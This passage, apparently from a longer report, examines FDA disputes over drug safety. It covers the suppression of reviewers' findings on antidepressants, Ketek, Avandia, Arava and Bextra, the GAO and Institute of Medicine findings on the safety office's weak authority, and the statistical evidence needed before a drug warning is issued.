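Temple accepted the point about random errors, but he worried that the errors might not be random. Antidepressants can make people agitated or hostile, and if the doctors running the trials had mistaken such reactions for suicidal behavior, the false cases would have been mainly in the group on the drug. He also noted that the standard questionnaires in these trials asked patients about suicidal thoughts and showed no increase in them. Only a blind review of the cases could settle the matter, and the division had begun arranging one in the fall of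 2003, before Mosholder finished his report. Temple said nobody knew whether it would strengthen or weaken the finding.

He also feared the effects of a false alarm. About 1,600 Americans aged 15 to 19 had killed themselves in 2001, and he told reporters that "people could die" if the FDA frightened families away from treatment. That was a serious concern, although the agency had little evidence that any of these drugs except Prozac helped depressed children.

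These were good reasons to commission the Columbia review, but they did not require the FDA to keep Mosholder's result from its own advisers. Temple argued that the committee could not examine each case and that people would mistake the presentation for an official FDA conclusion. Yet the original notice had asked the committee for advice on how to analyze these data. When Representative Joe Barton, who chaired the hearing, pressed him, Temple conceded that the agency could probably have let Mosholder speak, presented its own critique and let the experts decide. He also said he was embarrassed that a medical journal had quoted him in August citing a case like the slap, because he had known by then that Mosholder's main result excluded such cases.

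The disagreement also divided the drug-safety office. Willy endorsed Mosholder's final report in March 2004, but two more senior managers, Anne Trontell and Mark Avigan, attached memos explaining their disagreements. Trontell, who would object to Graham's poster that August, had suggested a milder recommendation that doctors use the drugs with caution, but Mosholder declined it. The Senate Finance Committee heard that someone had offered him a chance to present in February if he changed his recommendations. In his House testimony, Mosholder mentioned no such offer and said the milder wording came up in discussions of his final report.

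### The leak investigation

The day before the February meeting, the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that the FDA had barred Mosholder from presenting his findings. On March 3, two agents from the agency's Office of Internal Affairs questioned him about the leak. They asked for a written statement, which he gave under penalty of perjury. He denied being the source.

In a letter included in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Questions FDA's Handling of Research on Antidepressants, Suicide* (2004), Grassley demanded to know the purpose of the investigation. The FDA replied that it wanted to determine whether anyone had improperly disclosed sensitive information. The investigation frightened the scientist's colleagues in the drug-safety office, who told Grassley's investigators that they believed its aim was to find the leaker and that they expected severe consequences for that person.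 Although an agency may have legitimate reasons to protect confidential data, the information leaked in this case was that a government scientist had found a danger to children and would not be presenting it.

A second dispute followed when Grassley's staff asked to interview Mosholder. He wanted to give them the sworn statement he had made to the agents so that he would not contradict it. FDA officials asked him to remove colleagues' names, for privacy, and all mention of the investigation, which was still open. Mosholder was willing to make the cuts if the document showed that he had. An FDA lawyer advised against disclosing the cuts, writing that it "simply invites the Committee to ask further questions about what was omitted".

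Mosholder replied that he was uncomfortable hiding from the senators that the document was not new. The FDA closed the investigation before his interview, and he handed over the statement with only the names removed. He kept his job, and his insurance paid for his lawyer. Grassley had meanwhile asked the FDA to tell its employees they were free to speak to Congress. By September 7 he had received no answer, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Seeks Complete Information from Food and Drug Administration* (2004).

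### The Columbia results and the boxed warning

The Columbia specialists reviewed the companies' cases and others that the companies had left out. Tarek Hammad, a safety analyst in Katz's division, used the specialists' classifications and more detailed data on individual patients. By mid-July 2004 he had found that suicidal thoughts and behavior were 1.8 times as frequent on the drugs as on a placebo. Temple put the rates at roughly 2 percent of patients on a placebo and 3.5 to 4 percent on a drug. He and Laughren told the House hearing that Hammad's result was essentially the same as Mosholder's.

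The new data weakened one part of Mosholder's recommendation. A government-funded trial in adolescents confirmed that Prozac relieved depression but also found more suicidal events on Prozac than on a placebo. Mosholder had steered doctors toward Prozac partly because it had seemed free of that risk. He now said doctors would have to weigh risk against benefit for Prozac too.

In September, Mosholder presented his findings to the FDA's advisers, seven months after he was originally scheduled to. They voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on all antidepressants, but opposed telling doctors never to prescribe them to children. Psychiatric News' *Congress Hammers FDA Over Handling of SSRIs* (2004) reported that the FDA ordered the boxed warning on October 15. Researchers later disagreed about whether the warning did more good than harm. The Columbia review had given the agency firmer grounds for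 the warning, but had not changed the estimate of the risk enough to justify keeping the earlier estimate from the committee.

The House investigators also found that in March 1996 James Knudsen, a reviewer in the same division, had asked Pfizer why children taking its antidepressant Zoloft seemed to have more suicidal events than adults did. The FDA had Pfizer's reply but no copy of his letter, and there was no sign that anyone had reviewed the reply.

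Laughren, Knudsen's supervisor, had concluded in 1996 that there was no cause for alarm. The trials had screened out adults with depression, while many of the children were depressed, so the two groups were not comparable. In the one controlled trial in children, the only suicidal event was in a child taking a placebo. That was a fair reading of very thin data. Laughren had also written that the FDA could look more critically once it had more trials. But when the agency later asked companies to test antidepressants in children, it did not ask them to look specifically for suicidal behavior.

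### Ross and Ketek

David Ross, a physician in the new-drug office, worked on the safety review of Ketek, an antibiotic from the company that became Sanofi-Aventis. In 2001 an advisory committee asked for more evidence about the drug's effects on the liver and other organs. The company responded by running a trial of about 24,000 patients in ordinary medical practices. FDA inspectors found serious problems at several of the busiest sites, and an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 patients later went to prison for fraud.

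Ross gave his account to a House subcommittee in February 2007 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that April. He said that managers presented the trial to the advisory committee in January 2003 without disclosing the suspected fraud, and pressed reviewers to soften their conclusions. The committee recommended approval. The FDA has said that it could not publicly discuss an open investigation and did not rely on the trial when it approved Ketek in April 2004. It relied instead on other trials and on side-effect reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. Ross objected that such reports could not show that a drug was safe.

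In early 2006 doctors reported that three patients had suffered severe liver damage after taking Ketek and that one of them had died. By Ross's account, the acting commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, called the Ketek reviewers to a meeting that June, compared the agency to a football team, and warned that people who took their disagreements outside it could be traded. Ross left for the Department of Veterans Affairs later that year. The day before he testified, the FDA withdrew its approval of Ketek for sinus infections and bronchitis, leaving the drug approved only for pneumonia.

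Most of the other disputes were about how to interpret evidence that everyone could see, but Ross's main charge was that the FDA had let its advisers vote on a trial that its own inspectors did not trust. That charge did not depend on whether Ketek was harmful.

### Johann-Liang and Avandia

Rosemary Johann-Liang was deputy director of the FDA division that looked for harms from drugs on sale. In early 2006 she approved a staff recommendation for a boxed warning about heart failure on Avandia and Actos, the two diabetes drugs that had replaced Rezulin. Both can make the body retain fluid, which strains the heart, and both labels already carried a less prominent warning.

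She later told congressional investigators that her superiors reprimanded her for signing the recommendation and took away her authority to approve others like it. They also removed her from further work on the two drugs. She left the FDA in 2007 for another post in the health department.

In May of that year the cardiologist Steven Nissen published an analysis of past trials that linked Avandia to heart attacks, a different problem from heart failure. Congress scheduled a hearing, and on the day it took place the FDA announced that it had asked for boxed warnings about heart failure on both drugs. Johann-Liang had approved that recommendation more than a year earlier. Her case was narrower than the later fight over heart attacks, because her superiors only needed to believe that a known risk deserved a more prominent place on the label, not that Avandia was too dangerous to sell.

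### How far the cases support Graham

Moulton, Nestor, Misbin and Ross all worked on the side of the agency that approved drugs, so the division between the new-drug and safety offices cannot fully explain why managers overruled them. Safety staff faced a further obstacle because the new-drug office could reject a recommendation even when their own managers supported it, as it did with one to withdraw the arthritis drug Arava.

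In the disputes after 1990, managers usually said that the evidence was incomplete, or that a milder measure such as blood tests or an existing warning would do. Sometimes they had a good case, as Temple did for the Columbia review. Their argument is harder to accept when they also controlled what outside experts could hear. Advisory committees voted on Rezulin without Gueriguian's review and on Ketek without knowing about the suspected fraud, and in February 2004 the committee on antidepressants did not see Mosholder's main result.

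The FDA does not appear to have fired any of these reviewers. It took away files, speaking slots and the authority to sign, or opened investigations. It later monitored the computers of staff who reviewed medical devices. Such measures are easier to defend as ordinary management than a dismissal, but colleagues who see them still learn what they may lose by dissenting.

These cases are also a selected sample. Reporters and congressional committees look for reviewers whose warnings came true, and a reviewer who fought a drug that later proved safe has little reason to testify about it. The cases show that Graham's treatment had precedents, but not how common it was. When a member of Congress asked Mosholder, he said that disagreements were not unusual at the FDA. He had never before lost a place on an advisory committee's agenda in his twelve years there, though he had heard of several similar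 incidents.

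## Why could the new-drug office overrule the drug-safety office?

Senator Grassley and Representative Barton, who had chaired the hearings on Vioxx and antidepressants, asked GAO to find out how the FDA made decisions about drugs already on sale. Between December 2004 and March 2006, GAO interviewed managers and staff in the new-drug and drug-safety offices, former FDA officials and outside experts. It also read the FDA's internal policies and reconstructed how the FDA had handled four drugs: Arava and Bextra for arthritis, Baycol for high cholesterol, and Propulsid for heartburn.

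GAO did not judge whether the FDA had interpreted the science correctly. It did not examine the new-drug office's internal meetings, found no documents for some events, and warned that its four cases could not be taken to represent all the agency's decisions. Its findings are therefore better evidence of who held which powers than of how often anyone misused them.

### Advice without authority

The drug-safety office could advise on actions but had almost no formal power to take them. According to the Institute of Medicine, its only formal authority was to exempt companies from some of the rules on reporting side effects.

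Graham had criticized this arrangement to the Senate because it left the new-drug office judging its own earlier approvals. GAO did not test whether this made officials slower to accept bad news about those drugs, and two of its cases suggest that it did not always slow them.

In April 2001 a safety evaluator contacted the new-drug office's medical officer for Baycol about patients who had died after their muscles broke down, especially at the highest dose. The medical officer agreed that the reports were alarming and asked for more analysis. In July both offices met the manufacturer, which withdrew the drug in August. In December 1997 the new-drug office's own medical officer argued for taking another drug, Propulsid, off the market because it could disturb the heart's rhythm. Some staff in both offices wanted stronger action, but the FDA chose to negotiate further changes to the label,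 and the drug stayed on sale until 2000.

The agency also had no written criteria for choosing between a label change, a boxed warning and a withdrawal. Several officials told GAO that the choice often depended on the judgment of whoever was reviewing the data. Two internal FDA reviews in 2000, one on Propulsid and one on Rezulin, had already recommended a more consistent approach. A safety evaluator who thought a drug needed a boxed warning therefore had no rule to cite if the new-drug office disagreed. GAO told a House subcommittee in March 2007 that the lack of criteria had probably contributed to the disagreements.

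The FDA had no policy on whether making recommendations was part of the safety staff's job. Their consults had once been technical summaries of side-effect reports, with little analysis and few proposals for action. Over time the analysis became more sophisticated and recommendations more common. The head of the new-drug division responsible for Arava objected when a consult recommended withdrawing the drug, because he considered that his own office's responsibility.

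### Who asked the questions and who could speak

The new-drug office made 71 percent of consult requests in fiscal year 2004, so it decided most of what the division worked on. Its share had grown over time, while the share that safety staff began themselves had shrunk. According to some safety staff, the new-drug office did not always explain what it wanted to know, and the two offices sometimes had little contact during the work.

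The new-drug office's director told GAO that the office controlled the agendas of most advisory committee meetings, including the choice of speakers. The FDA objected that the safety office often helped to plan meetings where its expertise mattered, and named two recent meetings at which safety staff had presented. But safety staff needed the new-drug office's agreement to speak, and it refused in March 2003, when a committee discussed Arava, and again in February 2004, when it kept Mosholder from presenting his analysis of antidepressants.

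After the Arava meeting, the safety office's epidemiologists and evaluators wrote to their directors asking for a policy on their role at such meetings. In December 2004 the epidemiologists told the director of the drug center that they should present all of their office's relevant data. An FDA official told GAO that neither request had received a written reply. The directors of the drug center and the new-drug office told GAO that, in retrospect, restricting Mosholder had been a mistake.

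### Unanswered consults

Safety staff said the new-drug office sometimes responded late to a finished consult or did not respond at all. Several described their work as falling into a "black hole" or an "abyss". The new-drug office's director conceded that his staff probably did not "close the loop" by, for example, explaining why they had rejected a recommendation. Some of his staff complained that the consults were too long and too academic.

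The safety office's managers were poorly placed to follow up on the missing answers. Their database recorded the number, type and author of the staff's consults, but not whether a consult recommended any action or what the new-drug office did about it. Managers therefore could not tell from the database whether a warning had been rejected or forgotten. When GAO asked for a summary of the recommendations that safety staff had made in 2004, the office could not provide one. Because of these gaps, nobody can now calculate how often the new-drug office turned down the safety staff's advice in those years.

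### A small office with changing leaders

The new-drug office had almost seven times as many staff as the safety office, and in fiscal year 2005 it spent $110.6 million, while the safety office spent $26.9 million. These figures overstate the imbalance somewhat, because the FDA estimated that the new-drug office spent 51 percent of its working time on safety, before or after approval. But much of that work was reviewing drugs not yet on sale, under deadlines.

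The fees that drug companies paid had widened the gap. From 1992 to 2002, the law barred the FDA from spending them on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress then let the agency spend about 5 percent of the fees on this monitoring, but only for newly approved drugs and only for up to three years after approval. The Institute of Medicine's *Introduction* (2007) argues that this funding and the FDA's weaker legal powers over drugs already on sale reinforced the separation between reviewing new drugs and monitoring approved ones.

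The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting. From October 2003 to January 2005, the acting director also ran the larger office that contained it. The safety office therefore had no full-time director during the disputes over antidepressants and Vioxx. One staff member told GAO that safety problems often take a long time to resolve, so leaders need to stay long enough to know them. The head of the drug center agreed that the turnover had hurt the staff's work and morale.

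### Arava

Arava came on the market in September 1998 as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. In trials it had raised some patients' liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, and the label mentioned this. In March 2001 a safety evaluator screening incoming reports found 11 cases of liver failure or fatal hepatitis among users. The evaluator recommended that the label mention deaths, and the head of the evaluator's division agreed. The new-drug office doubted that Arava had caused the cases and considered the existing label adequate.

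A year later the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to take Arava off the market, and the new-drug office asked the safety office to review the evidence. In their review, David Graham and his colleagues concluded that Arava substantially increased the risk of liver failure and that the FDA should withdraw it. They argued that label changes and regular blood tests had failed to control the risks of other drugs, and they did not expect these measures to work for Arava. Graham had made much the same argument about Rezulin in 1999.

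The new-drug office disagreed with the review. In October 2002 it assembled a panel of senior staff from the drug center, including managers from both offices, to examine the 16 American reports of acute liver failure. The review had rated 12 of these cases as probably due to Arava and four as possibly due to it. Most of the panel thought the drug was the likely cause in only two. The new-drug office also hired outside consultants, including two liver specialists, who found some possible cases but no definite ones.

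The safety office was itself divided. The head of the authors' division approved their review in November. The next month, another evaluator in the office, who had not worked on the review, examined 13 cases from abroad and found a possible link. But the director of the safety office and his superior both rejected the recommendation to withdraw the drug.

The two sides could interpret the same 16 reports differently because such reports rarely contain enough detail to identify a cause. Many of the patients had another illness or took another drug that could have harmed the liver. The new-drug division also thought some cases did not meet the medical definition of acute liver failure.

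On March 5, 2003, the FDA took the question to its outside arthritis experts. The new-drug division considered the safety review scientifically unsound and did not let its authors present it. According to the transcript, FDA's *Arthritis Advisory Committee* (2003), the members heard about it from Sidney Wolfe, the head of Public Citizen's health research group. Speaking as a member of the public, he summarized the review and complained that its authors could not speak. The data had been on the internet since at least the day before, but the committee could not question the FDA scientists who had made the case for withdrawal.

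Lawrence Goldkind, the deputy head of the new-drug division, presented his own analysis. He accepted that Arava had probably caused some cases of liver failure, but said that the great majority of the reports had other possible explanations. Nearly 3,000 patients had taken Arava in trials, and none had suffered liver failure. But trials of that size can miss a harm that affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Goldkind also described a study of insurance records that included about 2,600 Arava users, but acknowledged that it was too small to detect a harm affecting one person in 10,000.

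The trials were large enough, however, to cast doubt on the safety review's estimate. According to Wolfe, that estimate, adjusted for unreported cases, was that about one in 150 people would suffer acute liver failure over 23 months of continuous use. If the trial patients took Arava for six months on average, that rate would have produced about five cases. Trials leave out many of the most vulnerable patients, but the estimate still looks much too high. Later that month, the head of the drug center and her deputy sent the safety office a memo accusing it of a "bias toward concluding that the risk is as large as possible".

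The committee voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks, and that those risks were no greater than those of similar drugs. The vote may have been less independent of the new-drug office than it looked. Goldkind seems to have told the members that the two liver specialists his division had consulted were on the panel, although the transcript is garbled at that point. Even so, nearly everyone outside the safety staff who reviewed the cases had concluded that the evidence did not justify withdrawing the drug. *New Warnings About Fatal Liver Toxicity And Infections* (2004), published in the January issue of Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, accused senior managers of overruling and silencing their own experts, but did not mention the committee's vote or the outside specialists.

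The safety staff had a stronger case about Arava's label. In June 2003 the new-drug office added a bold warning about severe and sometimes fatal liver injury, although the committee had considered the existing warning sufficient, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Arava physical function claim, liver toxicity warning*. Twenty-seven months earlier, a safety evaluator had recommended that the label mention deaths.

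In July 2010 the FDA moved the liver warning on Arava's label into the boxed warning. A new review had found 49 cases of severe liver injury between August 2002 and May 2009, 14 of them fatal (FDA, 2010). Forty-six of the patients were also taking other medicines associated with liver damage, but the agency concluded that Arava had contributed. The drug remained available, with advice on which patients should not take it and how often to test the others.

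In its comments to GAO, the FDA cited Arava as an example of the drug center reaching consensus on a complicated problem, pointing to two meetings at which about 20 people from both offices had discussed the cases freely. But the safety reviewers were not part of any consensus. They submitted their recommendation to withdraw the drug in November 2002, the month after the senior panel voted against their reading of the cases.

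### Bextra

Both offices accepted that Bextra could cause severe skin reactions, but they disagreed about how serious the warning should be. In September 2002 the drug's manufacturer proposed adding the reactions to the label. The new-drug office consulted the safety staff, who agreed with the company, and the label changed in November.

In April 2003 the safety staff recommended against testing Bextra in children, who generally have these skin reactions more often than adults do. The new-drug office wanted the trials to go ahead because the drug might help children who could not tolerate other painkillers, but a former manager told GAO that the office eventually deferred to the safety staff. In July the safety staff updated their analysis and proposed naming one more type of skin reaction on the label, but the new-drug office did not reply. The former manager said the addition would have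 made little difference because the label already listed the most severe types.

In March 2004 the safety staff recommended a boxed warning, because the reporting rate was still far above that of similar drugs and doctors had no good way to predict who was at risk. Two division heads in the safety office approved the recommendation, but the new-drug office was not persuaded. In April the label gained a sentence saying some patients had died.

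The new-drug office then asked for more comparisons, including one in June with an antibiotic that contained a similar chemical component, sulfa. The safety staff thought this was the wrong comparison, because patients might reasonably accept more danger from an antibiotic for short, potentially life-threatening infections than from Bextra, a painkiller for chronic conditions. The medical officer insisted, so the staff made the comparison and found that the reporting rate was still higher for Bextra.

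In August, again at the new-drug office's request, the safety staff compared Bextra with Celebrex, Vioxx and a third arthritis drug, Mobic. They found no reported cases for Mobic. By then at least four deaths had been associated with Bextra, and the new-drug office asked the manufacturer for a boxed warning. The FDA did not announce the new warning until December, nine months after the safety staff proposed it.

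The comparison with Mobic was useful because it showed that patients had an alternative with no reported cases. But the safety staff had known since 2002 that the rate was higher for Bextra than for Celebrex and Vioxx, and each later analysis supported this. The new-drug office could keep asking for more evidence while the drug stayed on sale with the weaker warning, and the safety office could not set a deadline or take the disagreement to someone who had to rule on it.

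In February 2005, two advisory committees of outside experts, meeting mainly to discuss the heart risks of Bextra and similar drugs, voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Bextra on the market. Two months later the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw it anyway. The agency reasoned that Bextra shared the heart risks of its competitors, carried a greater risk of skin reactions, and had no proven advantage to make up for it.

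### Clinicians and epidemiologists

The decision-makers in the new-drug office were physicians, and the office's director told GAO that his staff wanted doctors to have a range of drugs for each disease. The safety office's epidemiologists studied a drug's effects on everyone who took it, and their office's stated goal was to reduce preventable deaths and injuries.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it for a year. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug will probably never see a case, but may see many patients who can work again because of the drug. An epidemiologist with records of 500,000 users will expect 50 cases a year. The doctor and the epidemiologist could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the drug should stay on sale, because that also depends on how much the drug helps and what else patients could take.

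Amye Leong, a patient who spoke at the Arava meeting, argued the clinician's side. Arthritis had put her in a wheelchair in her twenties, and she had since had 16 joint replacement operations. She listed dozens of side effects she had suffered from various drugs and said being able to move was worth all of them. She disclosed that Arava's manufacturer had paid part of her travel costs, but many patients with a disabling disease would say the same about side effects.

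The two professions also trusted different evidence. According to the Institute of Medicine, the new-drug staff often dismissed observational data as "soft", while the safety staff gave them great weight. The new-drug staff had some reason for caution. Observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, until a large randomized trial in 2002 indicated that it might harm them. But many questions about drugs already on sale had no trial to answer them, so treating observational evidence as unconvincing meant leaving the label unchanged.

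The new-drug office's division for psychiatric and neurological drugs had set up its own safety team of epidemiologists, and others in the drug center were interested in copying it. That division had kept Mosholder from presenting his results, so having its own epidemiologists did not prevent a dispute.

### What the Institute of Medicine found

The Institute of Medicine's committee published its findings in September 2006, six months after GAO. Committee members and staff visited the drug center twice and spoke confidentially with more than 30 current FDA employees and several former ones. At the committee's request, the center's director had written to all staff urging them to contact the committee if they wanted to discuss their work.

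People with complaints were probably more likely to accept that invitation, and readers cannot check what they said in confidence. The committee also relied on GAO's report for several of its points, so the two investigations only partly confirm each other. The committee did not review in depth how the FDA had handled particular drugs. But it also spoke to senior managers, whose accounts of the safety office support the staff's complaints.

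When the committee asked about the divide between the two offices, the center's leaders said the safety office could not take on a larger role because it lacked trained staff and analytic sophistication, and did not properly understand the data behind approvals. The committee also heard that the conflict was "simply a squabble" that did not deserve management's attention. It concluded that the center's leaders regarded the safety staff as marginal.

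The managers may have been right about some of the office's work, as the Arava estimate suggests. But the center had reorganized the office four times in a decade, and its leaders had changed repeatedly. The committee found little evidence that anyone had strengthened it. The office needed better staff and steadier leadership, but managers cited its weaknesses as a reason to keep its role small.

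The committee thought this low standing and the safety office's lack of formal power reinforced each other. Safety staff had little part in reviewing new drugs, so they had few chances to learn about the benefits their critics accused them of ignoring. Staff in the new-drug office were short of time and had little opportunity to learn what epidemiology could offer. The committee also noted that when safety staff's findings reached the press, FDA spokespeople had belittled the work several times instead of saying the agency would look into it.

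### The case for one decision-maker

The FDA had a serious argument for leaving the decision with the new-drug office. Withdrawing a drug protects some patients and takes a treatment away from others, so whoever decides must consider both groups. The new-drug office's physicians had spent years with the trial data and knew what alternatives patients had. An office that looked only for harm might recommend too many withdrawals, because it would never have to answer for a drug that patients could not get. The Institute of Medicine accepted much of this reasoning. It opposed moving safety work to a separate center or agency and proposed that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval.

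The argument is a good reason for one person or office to weigh benefits against risks, but that need not be the office that approved the drug. The director of the drug center oversaw both offices and could have ruled on their disputes. This would not always have helped the safety staff, since the director sided with the new-drug office in the dispute over Arava. But someone who had not approved the drug would have had to make a decision and explain it. The need for a single decision-maker also does not justify leaving consults unanswered or letting one side choose the witnesses.

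The FDA also told GAO that the two offices cooperated in the vast majority of cases, and staff in both offices said they usually agreed. That is plausible, since most consultations probably involved routine matters or clear problems such as Baycol. The power to decide mattered in the remaining cases, when the evidence was uncertain and each side had a reasonable argument.

California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds* recorded differing reactions to the GAO report. Barton thought the system was "not in crisis" but might need "some fine-tuning". Grassley called the agency's problems "systemic and cultural", and Wolfe described a "dangerous imbalance of power" between the two offices.

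The FDA called GAO's conclusions reasonable but objected to the description of the safety office as a "consultant", saying the drug center considered the two offices "co-equal partners" in identifying and resolving safety problems. GAO kept the word, replying that the new-drug office had the final say over what to do about a drug on sale, that the safety office could not make decisions independently, and that both offices called the safety staff's reports "consults".

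## How much evidence should a safety warning need?

The drug center had no written criteria for deciding when to act on a drug's harms. Graham told the Senate that the new-drug office usually approved a drug only if there was at least a 95 percent probability that it worked, and that it demanded the same certainty before accepting that a drug was unsafe.

He told the senators that most people take an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain, but by the drug center's standard they would wait for 95 percent. He also said that if a pistol had bullets in 90 of its 100 chambers, the center would conclude that it was not loaded.

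### What a 5 percent test measures

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug made no difference. Graham wrongly treated it as the probability that the drug is harmless, but a P value of 0.10 does not mean that 90 of the 100 chambers in his gun analogy hold a bullet.

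The probability of harm also depends on how likely the harm seemed before the study. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to show how much this matters. Suppose a trial links a drug to a harm with a statistically significant P value of 0.03.

| Chance of harm before the trial | Highest chance after it |
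|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 25 percent | 78 percent |
| 67 percent | 95 percent |

If nobody had reason to suspect the harm, an official who acted on this result would be wrong at least nine times in ten. The 5 percent test can therefore be too lax. It can also be too strict, because when earlier evidence already points to a harm, a result that misses significance can still leave the harm likely. The Kaiser study's result for lower doses of Vioxx just missed significance, with a P value of about 0.054. If someone had thought after VIGOR that those doses had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, the Kaiser result could have raised that probability to as much as 86 percent, assuming the study was free of bias.

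The FDA's drug center did not always require statistical significance. Baycol left the market after muscle breakdown was reported more than 50 times as often as with similar drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine, case reports led to more than half of the 36 drug withdrawals in the US since 1956. For common events such as heart attacks, however, officials wanted trials.

### The burden of proof

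Graham's argument is stronger as a point about who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear. Before approval, the company has to prove that its drug works. If its trials are too small to show this, the FDA does not approve the drug, which protects patients from a medicine that might not work. When officials apply the same test to a suspected harm, they start by assuming the drug is harmless. If the studies are too small to show the harm, the drug stays on sale with its old label.

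The same reversal affects how researchers analyze a trial. They usually count patients in the group they were assigned to, even if the patients stop taking the drug. This makes it harder to show that a drug works, so it is a cautious test of benefit. But patients who have stopped are probably no longer at risk from the drug, and counting them can hide a harm. In 2010, Graham and a colleague raised this objection to RECORD, a trial that compared the diabetes drug Avandia with other treatments. They wanted to count only the time when patients were taking the drug. The Institute of Medicine agreed that the usual method could miss harms but warned that their alternative could also mislead, since patients who stop a drug may differ from those who continue.

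A regulator can put the burden of proof on the company by requiring it to show that its drug is not worse than an alternative by more than a set margin. Too little evidence then counts against the drug. However, a carelessly run trial can help the company, because missing data and patients who skip their pills make the two groups look alike. Whoever chooses the margin also decides how much extra harm is acceptable. The RECORD trial allowed a 20 percent increase in risk, which an FDA briefing document called "clinically excessive".

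### How many patients a trial needs

Graham told the senators that proving a harm with 95 percent certainty often takes extremely large studies, and that "those large studies can't be done". A standard formula gives the number of patients required in each of two groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients who suffer the harm without the drug, and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the drug. The value of z₁ depends on the false alarm rate the researchers will accept. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5 percent test, which checks for a difference in either direction and has a 5 percent chance of finding one when none exists. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, or its chance of detecting a real difference. It is 0.84 for the conventional 80 percent power, which leaves a one in five chance of missing the harm.

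Suppose a drug doubles a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The formula gives 2.8² × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, so the trial needs about 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 altogether. The last stage of testing before approval involves 600 to 3,000 patients on average. With 1,500 patients in each group, the expected result is one or two cases without the drug and three with it, a difference that often arises by chance.

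Common harms are easier to detect. A trial needs about 7,700 people per group to detect a rise in a harm's frequency from 1 to 1.5 percent, even though the relative risk is only 1.5. VIGOR's groups were just over half that size, but the trial could detect the heart attacks at the high dose of Vioxx because they were five times as frequent as in the comparison group.

Graham overstated the difficulty, since researchers have run trials this large. After Vioxx was withdrawn, the PRECISION trial compared Celebrex with two older painkillers in more than 20,000 arthritis patients, but its results did not appear until 2016. Large trials can also be expensive. One trial of blood-pressure drugs cost an estimated $125 million, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), although British researchers had run big, simple trials on modest budgets. If the FDA waits for such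 a trial before acting, millions of people may take the drug in the meantime.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Instead of requiring a fixed level of certainty, an official can compare the cost of ignoring a real danger with the cost of a false alarm. The official should act when

p × C > (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability that the drug causes the harm. C is what patients lose, on balance, if the drug is harmful and the agency leaves it alone. B is the benefit they lose if the agency acts against a drug that is harmless.

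In the earlier example of an imaginary arthritis pill, 30 of 10,000 users had heart attacks, compared with 20 of 10,000 users of an older painkiller. The P value is about 0.16, so the difference is far from significant. But suppose similar drugs have caused heart attacks, and reviewers think there is a 40 percent chance that this one does too. If it does, its two million users suffer 2,000 extra heart attacks a year. Suppose also that the pill prevents 400 serious stomach bleeds a year that the older drug would cause, and that a bleed is as bad as a heart attack.

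If the pill is harmful, switching everyone to the older drug prevents 2,000 heart attacks but causes 400 bleeds, so C is 1,600. If it is harmless, switching causes only the 400 bleeds, so B is 400. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 640 for acting and 240 for waiting. The agency should therefore act now, even though a trial with an 80 percent chance of confirming the danger would need about 39,000 people in each group.

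With these numbers, the agency should act at any probability above 20 percent. If the pill prevented 1,900 bleeds instead of 400, the threshold would rise to 95 percent. The standard that Graham attributed to the drug center would therefore suit a drug whose benefits nearly matched the suspected harm, but not one that patients could easily replace.

According to the Institute of Medicine, there is no agreed way to set the initial probability, and two scientists who start from different ones can draw different conclusions from the same data. Its committee suggested that even rough ranges, such as 1 to 5 percent or 15 to 50 percent, would help if reviewers explained their choice. The committee also thought the certainty required should vary with the consequences, from 95 percent for some decisions to less than 50 percent for others.

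### The FDA's written standard

Under the FDA's labeling guidance, *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a warning needs "reasonable evidence" that the drug causes the harm, but not proof or 95 percent certainty. A draft the FDA published in January 2006 already used this test.

The 2011 guidance suggests seven things to consider:

- how often people report the harm
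- whether it is more frequent on the drug than on a placebo or another treatment in controlled trials
- whether it increases with the dose
- whether it fits what is known about how the drug works
- whether its timing fits
- whether it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient resumes it
- whether related drugs cause it

None of these requires statistical significance. VIGOR had met the criterion for controlled trials by 2000, and the Kaiser study later found a larger risk at higher doses.

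The guidance is stricter about contraindications, which tell doctors not to use a drug in certain patients. For a harm already seen in patients, the causal link should ordinarily be well established, and the risk should clearly outweigh any benefit. The difference makes sense if the aim is to limit the harm from mistakes, because doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries a warning to patients who need it.

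But reviewers can interpret "reasonable" differently. Beasley and Tamura, in a document published by INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, wrote that as far as they knew no regulator had ever defined or quantified the term. An official could accept the test and still conclude that an observational study did not meet it.

### The case against acting on weaker data

Hormone replacement therapy was the standard example of how observational studies can go wrong. A 2002 trial contradicted the observational findings. For every 10,000 women who took estrogen plus progestin for a year, there were 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers than among women on a placebo. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

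A common explanation is that women who chose hormones were already healthier and better off. Studying more women would not have removed this bias, because a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance.

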